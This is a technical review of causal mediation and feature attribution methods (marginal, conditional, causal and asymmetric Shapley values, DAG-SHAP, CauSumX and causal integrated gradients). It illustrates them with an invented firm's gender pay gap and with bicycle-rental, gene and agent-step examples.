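*Can Causality Cure Confusion Caused By Correlation (in Software Analytics)?* (2026) builds decision trees and drops a variable if it gives almost no information about the outcome once another variable is known. This filter is meant for confounding, but it also drops gender when gender affects pay only through experience. The paper acknowledges that the filter cannot establish causal direction and that it removes "fully-mediated associations", which the paper assumes are more likely to be spurious. At the firm, the filter would discard both gender and parking.

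### Rules that report a total effect

To keep mediators out, a program needs information about which variables the suspected cause affects. *Causal Inference* (2025) sets out the usual guide, the back-door criterion. The analyst adjusts for variables that block every path that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause, and excludes anything the cause affects, directly or through other variables. If the data include every variable in the graph, adjusting for the direct causes of the suspected cause is enough.

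CauSumX, introduced in *Summarized Causal Explanations For Aggregate Views* (Youngmann, Cafarella and colleagues, 2024), applies this criterion to database queries. It answers questions such as why developers' average salaries differ between countries. The user supplies a causal graph. CauSumX uses Apriori to find groups of countries, searches for the conditions that raise or lower salaries most within each group, then selects a few rules that together cover most of the countries. Each rule's score is an average effect within the group, adjusted for the confounders in the graph.

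With the right graph, this score would separate the three variables at the invented firm:

| Condition | Odds ratio for low pay | Matching on experience or gender | Total effect on pay, given the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3.5 | Reject | −6,000 |
| No parking space | 3.5 | Reject | 0 |
| Short experience | Infinite | Accept | −20,000 |

Gender has no causes in the graph, so the program would compare the averages for men and women without adjustment. It would adjust for experience when estimating the effect of parking, and the apparent effect would disappear.

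Youngmann and colleagues applied CauSumX to the Stack Overflow survey and found that being under 35 with a master's degree had the largest positive effect on salaries in European countries, about $36,000 a year. In their example graph, education affects job role, so role is not a confounder for education, and the estimate includes any gain from a degree leading to a better-paid role. They also tried a method that picks conditions by how much information they give about salary, and it favoured years of coding experience, although by their estimates age and role had larger causal effects.

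A total effect still does not show the path. "Being a woman lowers pay by 6,000" is better founded than "woman, so below 50,000", but the firm's director could misread it in the same way.

Two successors to CauSumX avoid such rules by reporting effects only for things that people can change. In FairCap, a general system that Li, Levy and colleagues tested on the same survey, gender can define the group that a rule applies to but cannot be the cause. For example, FairCap recommends a bachelor's degree in computer science for people with six to eight years of coding experience, and estimates that it would add 14,900 dollars a year for those in poorer countries and 17,800 for everyone else. FairCap can also require that a rule help both groups by similar amounts. At the invented firm, "gain long experience" would pass that check because it adds 20,000 for men and women alike, but the rule would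 not show that women get less chance to follow it.

The other successor finds conditions that affect two groups differently. In *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, Blau, Fariha and colleagues (2025) ask why data and business analysts in the survey earn more than back-end developers. Among white respondents aged 25 to 34, they estimate that six to eight years of professional experience adds about 44,000 dollars for analysts and 10,000 for developers. This method finds differences in the return to experience, like those at the firm with two pay scales. At the original firm, experience raises everyone's pay equally, so the method would find nothing, even though differences in experience account for the whole pay gap.

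The methods differ in what a rule reports and how they treat mediators:

| Method | What a rule reports | How it keeps mediators out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs (Li and colleagues) | Association left after matching, close to a direct effect | It does not |
| CRTRE (Wang and colleagues) | Association left after reweighting, close to a direct effect | It does not |
| CauSumX (Youngmann and colleagues) | Total effect within a group | Causal graph |
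| FairCap (Li, Levy and colleagues) | Total effect of something changeable, within a group | Causal graph |
| ExDis (Blau and colleagues) | Difference between two groups in the total effect of something changeable | Causal graph |

Choosing adjustment variables automatically is risky because the method may select a mediator. *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments* (2025) tests a method that selects adjustment variables by comparing data from several settings. When the process that assigned the treatment was the same in every setting, the method selected the causes of the treatment, and its estimates stayed fairly accurate even with a mediator in the data. When only the process behind the outcome was the same, the method selected the causes of the outcome, which usually included the mediator, and so it missed part of the effect.

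When a method relies on a causal graph, whoever draws the graph has to decide which variables act through others. CauSumX and ExDis both use the Stack Overflow survey, and Youngmann worked on both, but their example graphs disagree about experience. Years of coding affect a developer's role in the CauSumX graph, whereas role affects years of professional coding in the ExDis graph. An analyst estimating the total effect of experience on salary would therefore adjust for role under the ExDis graph but not under the CauSumX graph. If experience leads to better-paid roles, adjusting for role would remove that benefit from the estimate, and the analyst would still report the result as a total effect.

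## Which variable gets the credit in a feature attribution?

CauSumX requires a causal graph to score a rule, but most feature attribution software works without one. If a cause and its mediator are both inputs to the model, they split a fixed total of credit with any other inputs. That total is the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so more credit for the cause usually means less for the mediator, and vice versa.

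For the woman with short experience at the original firm, the model predicts 40,000, against an average of 51,000. Its inputs here are experience and gender, but its prediction does not depend on gender. A feature attribution has to divide the difference of −11,000 between these two inputs.

### How Shapley values divide a prediction

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Each member receives the average of what he or she adds, taken over all the orders in which the members could join. In a feature attribution, the inputs take the place of the members. The calculation starts at the baseline, reveals the inputs one at a time, records how far each one moves the expected prediction, and averages over all the orders:

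φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over all n! orders. S is the set of inputs revealed before i. The value function v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the conditions that only this way of dividing the total satisfies. Two inputs that always add the same amount get equal shares. An input that never adds anything gets zero. If two value functions are added together, each input's shares are added too.

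None of this determines the value function itself. A model needs a complete set of inputs to make a prediction, so the analyst must decide what to put in place of the ones not yet revealed. Marginal Shapley values draw them from the whole workforce, whatever the revealed inputs are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional Shapley values draw them only from employees who share the revealed values:

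v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

In these formulas f is the model, x_S are the employee's revealed values and X_rest are the inputs still to be filled in. (Some papers call the two versions "interventional" and "observational".) For this woman, they differ at one point:

| What is known | Marginal expected prediction | Conditional expected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51,000 | 51,000 |
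| She is a woman | 51,000 | 48,000 |
| She has short experience | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Both | 40,000 | 40,000 |

In the marginal version, revealing gender never changes the prediction, so gender gets zero and experience gets −11,000. In the conditional version, the credit depends on which variable is revealed first. If gender comes first, it gets −3,000 and experience gets the remaining −8,000. If experience comes first, it gets the full −11,000 and gender gets zero. Averaging the two orders gives −1,500 for gender and −9,500 for experience.

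If we delete experience from the inputs and retrain the model, its best prediction is each gender's average, which is 48,000 for any woman. With only one input, both versions attribute −3,000 to gender.

| Attribution | Prediction | Gender | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 40,000 | 0 | −11,000 |
| Conditional | 40,000 | −1,500 | −9,500 |
| Experience not an input | 48,000 | −3,000 | – |

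The firm is the same in every row, yet gender's credit ranges from nothing to the whole of the gap being explained.

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is a simpler measure that describes a model's accuracy over a whole data set rather than a single prediction. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each employee gets a random colleague's value, and records how much the model's error rises. Here, shuffling gender leaves the error at zero. Shuffling experience puts 49.5% of employees in the wrong category on average, and the prediction for each of them is off by 20,000, so the average error rises to 9,900.

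*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) compares permutation importance with a measure based on retraining the model without the variable, using data from 731 days of a bicycle-rental scheme. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began rank among the six most important variables on both measures, but in different orders. Under the retraining measure, a variable gets credit only for information that the other variables lack. A high permutation score can come partly from a variable's association with other inputs, even if the variable is unrelated to rentals.

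### The case for giving an unused input nothing

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the correct attribution for gender is zero. They treat the model as a causal system in which the inputs cause the output, and they separate a person's real attributes from the values entered into the model. Changing the gender entry from "woman" to "man" changes neither the person's career nor the other entries. Averaging over the other inputs without conditioning on gender therefore gives exactly the result of intervening on the gender input. The argument needs no assumption about how gender and experience are related in the real world.

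They show what goes wrong otherwise with a model whose two yes-or-no inputs always agree. The model returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the prediction is 1, the baseline is ½, and each input gets a conditional Shapley value of ¼. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that an input which adds nothing gets nothing, even though the model ignores the second input. The rule applies to the value function, which is the prediction one should expect given the known inputs, and knowing the second input changes that prediction.

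Conditional values can also hide an input that the model uses. Suppose the firm paid every woman 3,600 more than a man with the same experience, and the model learned this too. For a woman with short experience, revealing gender first would lower the expected prediction by 1,200, because women's shorter average experience outweighs the bonus. Revealing gender second would raise it by 1,200. These changes average to a conditional value of zero, although changing the gender field would change the prediction by 3,600. The marginal value would be +1,800. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, a Shapley value of zero does not imply that an input contributes nothing.

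The experiments offered in support of marginal values add little to these arguments. Janzing and colleagues compared both versions with a "true" attribution for linear models and found that the marginal version came closer. But they defined the true attribution as an input's coefficient times the input's distance from its average, which is the marginal value for a linear model.

Chen and colleagues ran a more practical test on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further under the marginal ranking. This was also expected, because the model was linear in the log odds and marginal values measure the effect of resetting one input while leaving the rest alone. The test does show that the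 marginal ranking suits an applicant who can change one field at a time, but paying off a large debt may change several fields at once.

### The case for crediting causes behind the inputs

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that marginal Shapley values can represent only direct effects, so they leave out root causes such as genetic markers, however strong their indirect effects. They also draw on a psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. In their example, the temperature is 13 degrees on two days, one in autumn and one in winter. That is cool for autumn and warm for winter, but marginal values explain the predicted bicycle rentals in the same way on both days.

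The firm has a similar pair of employees. A man with short experience also has a predicted salary of 40,000, and his marginal values are the same as the woman's, zero for gender and −11,000 for experience. But only 30% of the men have short experience, compared with 60% of the women, and conditional values reflect this difference. The man's are +1,500 for gender and −12,500 for experience.

An unused variable can also matter because other inputs stand in for it. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which a lender discriminates through a proxy such as the applicant's neighbourhood. A marginal attribution would give race zero credit in such a model. Conditional values can give credit to a variable that was never an input. Chen and colleagues showed this with health records from 25,535 people and a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to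 predict death within five years. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received conditional credit because it varies with variables that were. They suggest using this property to find hidden dependence on a sensitive variable, although they acknowledge that a simple check of correlations could find it too.

Another weakness of marginal values is that filling in inputs independently creates people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of service. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows the same problem with two correlated inputs, where some of the points used for marginal averaging lie well outside the training data. The model has learned little about such cases, but its predictions for them affect the credit each variable gets.

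Ewald and colleagues give an example in which this changes the result. Two of their simulated variables were almost identical and unrelated to the outcome. A linear model gave them weights of 0.36 and −0.36, so their effects cancelled out on the original data. Shuffling either variable broke the link between them and raised the error, so permutation importance rated both as relevant. The same weakness can be used to deceive. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who designed models that discriminate when given realistic applicants but behave differently on the artificial combinations, so that the explanations look fair.

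Conditional values avoid impossible people, but the analyst has to estimate how the inputs vary together for every possible set of revealed inputs. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million sets. The credit also depends on which variables the analyst lists. Suppose the firm's records include each employee's title, Mr or Ms, which always matches gender. Adding title to the woman's conditional attribution gives −1,000 to gender, −1,000 to title and −9,000 to experience. Gender loses a third of its credit, but gender and title together get more than gender had alone. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different figures. They call the choice between the two versions of these values a catch-22.

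### Which version does a user need?

Chen and colleagues' distinction between being true to the model and true to the data resolves much of this dispute. A woman who wants to know how the model reached 40,000 needs the marginal answer, because changing the gender field would not change that figure. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a prohibited field also needs the marginal answer. But an auditor who suspects that other fields are proxies for the prohibited one needs to know how the inputs vary together, which marginal values don't show.

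The conditional version also suits a biologist deciding which genes to study next. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) recommends it when the question is which variables carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. For that purpose, the paper considers the impossible combinations a real drawback of the marginal version. The choice of model also matters. In their gene experiment, Chen and colleagues also trained a model that spreads its weight over genes that vary together. With this model, marginal values identified more of the true genes than with a model that picked out a few, and did about as well as conditional values. Fitting this model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

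The label on an attribution often doesn't show whether it is marginal or conditional. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee created SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Their 2017 paper defined the conditional version, but one of its main algorithms assumed that the inputs were independent and so calculated the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to dissuade others from trying to improve the software by bringing it closer to the definition. Many still did so, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) now describes the conditional version as standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, including the value function.

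The firm's director wants to know what would raise women's pay, and neither version answers that question. The marginal value of zero means only that the model's output does not depend on the gender field. Gender does affect pay, but the conditional value of −1,500 does not show this, because parking would have received the same value.

### The same credit for a cause and a bystander

Employees without a parking space average 48,000, as women do. For someone with short experience and no space, a conditional attribution therefore gives −1,500 to parking and −9,500 to experience. A third variable could share a cause with experience. Suppose the firm changed its staff badge design some years ago, so that the date of hiring determines an employee's badge and largely determines their experience. If the numbers match those for gender, a new-style badge also gets −1,500.

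| Variable the model does not use | Relation to experience | Conditional value | Would changing it affect pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Cause | −1,500 | Yes |
| Parking space | Effect | −1,500 | No |
| Badge design | Shares a common cause | −1,500 | No |

Heskes and colleagues prove the general result for a linear model that uses only the second of two related inputs. They consider four causal structures: the first input causes the second, the second causes the first, a hidden variable causes both, or each affects the other. The observed data and the conditional values are the same in all four. The first input, which the model does not use, always gets half of the change in the prediction expected from observing that input alone.

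The conditional value is therefore a poor estimate even when the unused variable is a cause. Being a woman lowers expected pay by 3,000 relative to the firm-wide average, but the attribution is only half of that because gender gets no credit in the order that reveals experience first. When the unused variable is an effect, such as parking, credit runs opposite to the direction of causation. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) calls this kind of error "causal reversion".

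Including both variables does not help. If the firm allocates parking without regard to gender among people with the same experience, the attributions for a woman with short experience and no parking space are −1,444 for gender, −1,444 for parking and −8,111 for experience. More data would make these figures more precise but would not distinguish the cause from the variable that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values and the related asymmetric Shapley values are designed to make this distinction, but both need causal knowledge that the data do not supply.

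### Testing whether one variable accounts for another

In *Relative Feature Importance*, König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) look for indirect influence without giving an unused input any credit. They measure how much importance a *used* input loses when the calculation preserves its link to another variable. At the firm, the analyst would shuffle experience among the women and among the men separately. Each gender keeps its own share of long experience, so the error comes only from differences in experience within each gender. This shuffle puts 42% of men and 48% of women in the wrong experience category, and the average error rises by 9,000, compared with 9,900 when experience is shuffled across all employees. The difference of 900 reflects the link between gender and experience.

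The same method can test whether a third variable accounts for that link. Suppose women have less experience only because managers give them fewer early postings: 80% of men get one, but only 20% of women do. Whatever their gender, 80% of people with a posting gain long experience, compared with 30% of people without one. These figures reproduce the firm's rates of long experience, 70% for men and 40% for women.

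| Shuffle experience among | Rise in average error |
|---|---|
| All employees | 9,900 |
| Employees of the same gender | 9,000 |
| Employees with the same posting history | 7,400 |
| Employees with the same posting history and gender | 7,400 |

When the shuffle is done within groups that share a posting history, also grouping by gender makes no difference. Postings therefore account for the whole link between gender and experience. If women with a posting still left the firm sooner than men with one, the last figure would be lower than 7,400. Posting history doesn't have to be an input to the model, so an auditor can use records that the developers never had.

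König and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data in which X1 affected the outcome by two routes, one through X2 and then X3, and the other through X4. A linear model gave X3 and X4 weights of about 1 and the other variables almost no weight, so permutation importance was zero for X1 and X2. Both X3 and X4 lost importance relative to X1, that is, when the shuffle preserved their relationship with X1. When the shuffle already preserved their relationship with X2, adding X1 made no difference to X3 but lowered the importance of X4 further, because X2 accounted only for the first route. If X1 were gender and X2 a legitimate job requirement, X4 would be the input to investigate.

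The method is now available in standard software, including an R package described in *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026). If the shuffle ignores ties to some of the other inputs, it can still create impossible combinations, and Ewald and colleagues show that a variable unrelated to the outcome can then appear important. König and colleagues warn that a score of zero is difficult to interpret, because the model may have missed a real relationship.

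A drop in importance is easier to interpret, but it shows only that two variables are related, not which one affects the other or whether either does. Shuffling experience among employees with the same parking status also gives 9,000.

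## Can an attribution separate direct from indirect influence?

Shuffling cannot show whether gender or parking affects experience, so several newer methods require a causal graph as well as the model and the employee's record. With the graph, they can credit gender for its effect on experience and assign no credit to parking. Some also divide a variable's credit into direct and indirect parts.

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced, change only the value function. They fill in the unrevealed inputs with the values those inputs would take if somebody had set the revealed ones:

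v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

"Do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention, as opposed to an observation. Setting gender to "woman" lowers the chance of long experience, because the arrow runs from gender to experience, so the expected prediction falls from 51,000 to 48,000. Taking away a parking space does not change experience, so the expected prediction stays at 51,000, even though employees without a space average 48,000. Revealing either variable after experience does not change the expected prediction. For someone with short experience, averaging the two orders attributes −1,500 to being a woman and zero to having no parking space.

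Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat had already proposed another way to use causal knowledge. Like the conditional version, their asymmetric Shapley values rely on observed associations, but they drop every order that reveals an effect before its cause. Here that leaves only the order with gender before experience. Gender gets −3,000, the full amount by which a woman's expected pay falls below the firm's average, and experience gets −8,000.

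Heskes and colleagues point out that an analyst can use either idea alone or both together:

| Variable the model does not use | Relation to experience | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Cause | −1,500 | −3,000 | −1,500 | −3,000 |
| Parking space | Effect | −1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Badge design | Shares a common cause | −1,500 | −1,500 | 0 | 0 |

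Neither badge design nor experience causes the other, so the asymmetric conditional version keeps both orders of the two features and still gives badge design some credit. The causal versions give it zero because a new badge would not change anybody's experience.

### Splitting a credit into two parts

For each order, Heskes and colleagues divide a variable's contribution by changing its value in two stages. The first stage enters the new value into the model but leaves the unrevealed variables as they were. The second lets those variables respond:

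direct part = E[f(xᵢ, X_later) | do(x_earlier)] − E[f(Xᵢ, X_later) | do(x_earlier)]

indirect part = E[f(xᵢ, X_later) | do(x_earlier, xᵢ)] − E[f(xᵢ, X_later) | do(x_earlier)]

Here x_earlier are the values already revealed and X_later are the variables still to come. At the original firm, gender's direct part is zero because the model ignores gender. The firm with two pay scales is a better test. Suppose a model learns its scales exactly, and take a woman with short experience. Her predicted pay is 38,000 and the firm's average is 49,600, so there is a shortfall of 11,600 to divide. If gender comes first, the calculation goes like this:

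1. Enter "woman" but draw experience from the whole workforce, of whom 55% have long experience. The expected prediction is 0.55 × 56,000 + 0.45 × 38,000 = 47,900, so gender's direct part is −1,700.
2. Let experience respond to gender. The expected prediction falls to the women's average of 45,200, so gender's indirect part is −2,700.
3. Reveal short experience. The prediction falls to 38,000, so experience gets −7,200.

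These figures are closely related to the effects in mediation analysis. The −1,700 is half of the natural direct effect of −3,400, and the −2,700 is half the size of the 5,400 that women would gain from having men's experience. The figures are halved because women make up half of the workforce used as the baseline, so learning that an employee is a woman moves the expectation only halfway from the men's average to the women's.

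If experience comes first, it gets −10,600, and gender then gets −1,000. The −1,000 is all direct, because no other variable is left to change in response to gender. Averaging the two orders gives gender a direct part of −1,350 and an indirect part of −1,350, and gives experience −8,900.

The direct and indirect parts of gender's credit now look equal, although mediation analysis found the indirect effect to be larger. This is a result of averaging over the orders in which variables are revealed. With one mediator, half of the orders reveal the mediator before the cause, and the cause gets no indirect credit in those, whereas the direct part counts in both kinds of order. Symmetric causal values therefore identify the route correctly but understate indirect influence, so the ratio of the two parts does not measure the ratio of the two effects.

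### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict daily rentals from the long-term trend, the season and four weather measurements. In their graph, season affects the weather, and the weather variables affect one another in unspecified ways.

Two days in 2012 had almost the same temperature and almost the same prediction. On 10 October it was 13 degrees and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On 3 December it was 13.27 degrees and the model predicted 6,241. The methods divided the credit as follows:

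| Method | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Almost none | Almost all, with much the same explanation on both days |
| Asymmetric | Most of the credit | Much less |
| Symmetric causal | A share | A share, with different explanations for the two days |

A simplified linear model shows why the versions differ. Let x₁ be the season and x₂ the temperature, both measured from their averages. Suppose that season raises the expected temperature by αx₁ and that each degree adds β rentals. The marginal version assigns the full βx₂ to temperature. The asymmetric version assigns αβx₁ to season and β(x₂ − αx₁) to temperature, so temperature gets credit only for differing from what is usual at that time of year. In this model, 13 degrees would get negative credit in October and positive credit in December. The symmetric causal version assigns half of αβx₁ to season and the rest of βx₂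 to temperature.

Heskes and colleagues prefer the symmetric result here because it balances two extremes. Their preference is a judgement about what makes a good explanation, since no experiment could reveal the true division. They cite psychological theories on both sides, some suggesting that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios and others that people put most of the blame on the first event in a chain. They accept that asymmetric values may be preferable when there is a clear order in time.

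They also object that asymmetric values can jump when the analyst adds an arrow that carries no influence. For example, suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the prediction is 1, the baseline is ½ and each input gets ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, although the data and the model are unchanged. The other versions still give each input ¼.

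### Credit for arrows and paths

Another group of methods assigns credit to the graph's arrows and then sums it. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* describes two earlier examples. Shapley Flow assigns credit to whole paths from the graph's starting points to the prediction. The recursive Shapley values method first divides credit among the starting points and then passes it down through the graph.

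The paper objects that both methods let credit originate only at a starting point in the graph. At the original firm, the whole −11,000 would originate with gender, and experience would merely pass it on. This would be wrong, because 40% of women have long experience, so gender alone does not explain why this woman has little. An analyst could answer the objection by adding another starting point for everything else that affects experience.

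The paper's own method, DAG-SHAP (June 2026), treats each arrow as a member of the joint venture. "DAG" stands for directed acyclic graph, a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Revealing an arrow passes the employee's actual value along that arrow without changing the variable's other arrows. The method must reveal an arrow into a variable before the arrows out of it. A variable's credit is the sum of the credit for its outgoing arrows.

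The model for the firm with two pay scales has three arrows: from gender to experience, from gender to the prediction, and from experience to the prediction. Only three orders obey the rule. For the woman with short experience, averaging them gives −2,900, −1,367 and −7,333. Every method below has the same 11,600 to divide:

| Method | Gender, directly | Gender, through experience | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
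| Marginal | −1,350 | 0 | −10,250 |
| Symmetric causal | −1,350 | −1,350 | −8,900 |
| Asymmetric causal | −1,700 | −2,700 | −7,200 |
| DAG-SHAP | −1,367 | −2,900 | −7,333 |

DAG-SHAP addresses two criticisms of methods that reveal whole variables. Symmetric causal values include the order in which experience comes first, and in that order experience is credited with a shortfall that is partly due to gender. Asymmetric values avoid this, but they always measure a cause's contribution before its effects are known. They therefore assess this woman's direct pay penalty without using the fact that she has short experience, even though the penalty is smaller at short experience. One of DAG-SHAP's three orders does take her experience into account when assessing the penalty.

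However, an example in the paper exaggerates the advantage. The first variable is a random number between 0 and 1, the second is the first plus another random number from the same range, and the output is the larger of the two. For the values 1 and 2, the paper reports credits of ¾ and 1¼ under symmetric causal values, and 1½ and ½ under DAG-SHAP. The paper concludes that the first variable deserves more because it also helped to produce the second. But the calculation starts from an output of 0, while the average output under these assumptions is 1. Starting from 1 gives credits of ¼ and ¾ under symmetric causal values, and ½ each under DAG-SHAP. Crediting arrows still gives the first variable more than symmetric causal values do, but no longer gives it more than the second variable.

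### Requirements that conflict

The case for DAG-SHAP rests on four requirements: credit should follow causal effects, add up to the gap between prediction and baseline, include what a variable does in combination with its own effects, and exclude whatever the variable inherited from its causes. According to the paper, only DAG-SHAP meets all four. But its designers also chose the requirements, and a different method would come out best under other reasonable ones.

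For example, many people would want a variable to get no credit if the model never reads it, and a cause to get some credit if it lowers the prediction through a mediator. At the original firm, the model never reads gender, but gender lowers the prediction through a mediator, so no method can meet both requirements. Asymmetric values also give up Shapley's rule of equal treatment, as Heskes and colleagues acknowledge. Even requiring credits to add up to the gap is awkward, because the firm's natural direct and indirect effects don't add up to its pay gap.

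Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, start from a requirement that points the other way. Their test case is a signal that affects an outcome only through a mediator. All three variables average 0.5, and in the case to be explained all three equal 1. The best prediction of the outcome is simply the mediator's value, so there is 0.5 to divide:

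| Method | Signal | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Symmetric causal | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0.5 | 0 |
| DAG-SHAP | 0.5 | 0 |

Urbaniak and colleagues object to the tie in the second row because the two variables have different roles. They want the mediator to score higher, though they admit that this choice is a convention and that scoring it lower would be equally principled.

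Their own score asks two questions about each candidate cause. How far would the outcome move from what actually happened if the candidate had been different? And how far would it move anyway if the candidate had kept its actual value? The score is the first distance minus the second, averaged over many simulations. It gives the signal 0.249 and the mediator 0.283. In some simulations the method also holds other variables at their actual values, which widens the gap to 0.186 against 0.319. (The two wider figures hold different variables fixed, so they are not strictly comparable.)

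Reporting the direct and indirect parts of each causal Shapley value would distinguish the signal's role from the mediator's without any new score, even though their totals tie. Under the split that Heskes and colleagues derived, the signal's 0.25 is entirely indirect and the mediator's 0.25 is entirely direct.

In a second, harder example from Urbaniak and colleagues, a bank checks men's credit records but turns most women away without checking theirs. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is refused. Causal Shapley values assign 0.174 of the refusal to her credit and 0.107 to her gender. The graph cannot help, because neither variable affects the other. The new score gives gender 0.263 and credit 0.199, because some of its simulations hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check.

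The two methods explain different things. Shapley values divide the gap between Alice's predicted chance of refusal and the average applicant's, and her bad credit contributes to that gap. But Alice probably wants to know what happened in her own case, where the bank never looked at her credit. The other method answers that question, but it needs a complete causal model that can simulate what would have happened otherwise, and many such models can fit the same data.

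### Early and late steps of an agent

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents, which reach a decision through a series of model calls, searches and other actions. An early search might influence a loan decision directly or by changing what the agent does next. An agent's steps have a known order, and in principle a developer can rerun the agent with one step changed.

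Mahale tests the idea on an invented chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. Two idle steps affect nothing. The other two are retrieval and execution. Execution, the last step, copies retrieval's value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and execution values, which were both 1 in the run to be explained.

The obvious test is to redraw one step and let all the later ones run again with fresh randomness. By this measure, the first idle step has exactly the same effect as the retrieval, because rerunning everything after it redraws the retrieval too. Mahale's remedy is to reuse the original random numbers for the later steps. A further run then holds the later steps to what they actually did, which isolates the direct effect. The rest of the total is mediated:

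| Step | Total, fresh randomness | Total, original random numbers | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Idle | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The remedy can miss a step's influence, so a total effect of zero does not prove that the step did nothing. On the one run in ten where execution reverses the retrieval, the retrieval's direct and mediated effects cancel, as they can with the contraceptive pill. Its total effect is then exactly zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25.

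The share of an effect that is mediated is a popular summary, but it also can't be read as a proportion when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. In a variant of the chain, the retrieval has a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, for a total of +0.30, so the mediated "share" is 133%. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share in a pre-registered study, and now excludes steps where the two effects have opposite signs.

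The direct effect also needs caution, because measuring it means holding execution at its original value after changing the retrieval, a choice the agent would make only one time in ten. Reruns of a real agent may also give different results. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different texts, even on the setting meant to remove randomness.

Mahale also compared the method with an existing rule, which assigns responsibility to the last step that still had a detectable effect. The rule selected execution in all 60 runs, but retrieval had the largest total effect in 52 of them when effects were calculated with the original random numbers. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since the rule identifies where the outcome became settled and the largest total effect identifies whose action made the difference. The evidence so far comes only from invented chains,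 because Mahale had no live system on which to run the planned study.

### Scaling up to thousands of genes

Shapley calculations become slow as the number of variables grows. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) starts from a faster method, integrated gradients. This method moves all the inputs together from a baseline to their actual values in small steps. At each step, it multiplies each input's change by the slope of the prediction with respect to that input. It then adds up the results for each input over all the steps.

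Their version, published in October 2026, splits each input's movement in two. One part is what the input's causes predict, and the other is whatever remains. The chain rule of calculus then sends the predicted part back to the causes:

direct credit of i = ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂α) dα

indirect credit of i = Σⱼ ∫ (∂F/∂xⱼ)(∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα

F is the model, α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual values, and the sum covers the variables j that i affects. In the direct term, ∂xᵢ/∂α is the part of the change in xᵢ that its causes do not predict.

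The pay example shows the split if we treat yes-or-no variables as numbers and start from the average employee. For a woman with short experience, the experience variable falls from 0.55 to 0. Her gender predicts the drop from 0.55 to 0.40, and the remaining drop of 0.40 is attributed to experience itself. Multiplying each drop by the 20,000 premium gives −3,000 for gender and −8,000 for experience, the same as the asymmetric values.

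Michiels and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with between 100 and 1,000 variables, where the simulator gave the true effect of changing each one. For variables with no causes of their own, the method's ranking matched the true ranking almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values ranked them nearly as well, but took hours to compute, while the new method took minutes. They might have done better with more computing time, because the tests sampled only ten orders of the variables, and only four on the larger problems.

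The second test used simulated cells, with 2,548 genes in each data set before filtering. A neural network predicted how far each cell had developed, and the aim was to find the transcription factors, the genes that control other genes, that drove the process. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 100, the method scored 97.8. It also picked out the right transcription factors for each of six stages of development. The graph was the same for all six, which suggests that the method was not simply favouring whatever stood at the top of it. Ordinary integrated gradients picked out the right factors for none of the six stages, and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, did so for two.

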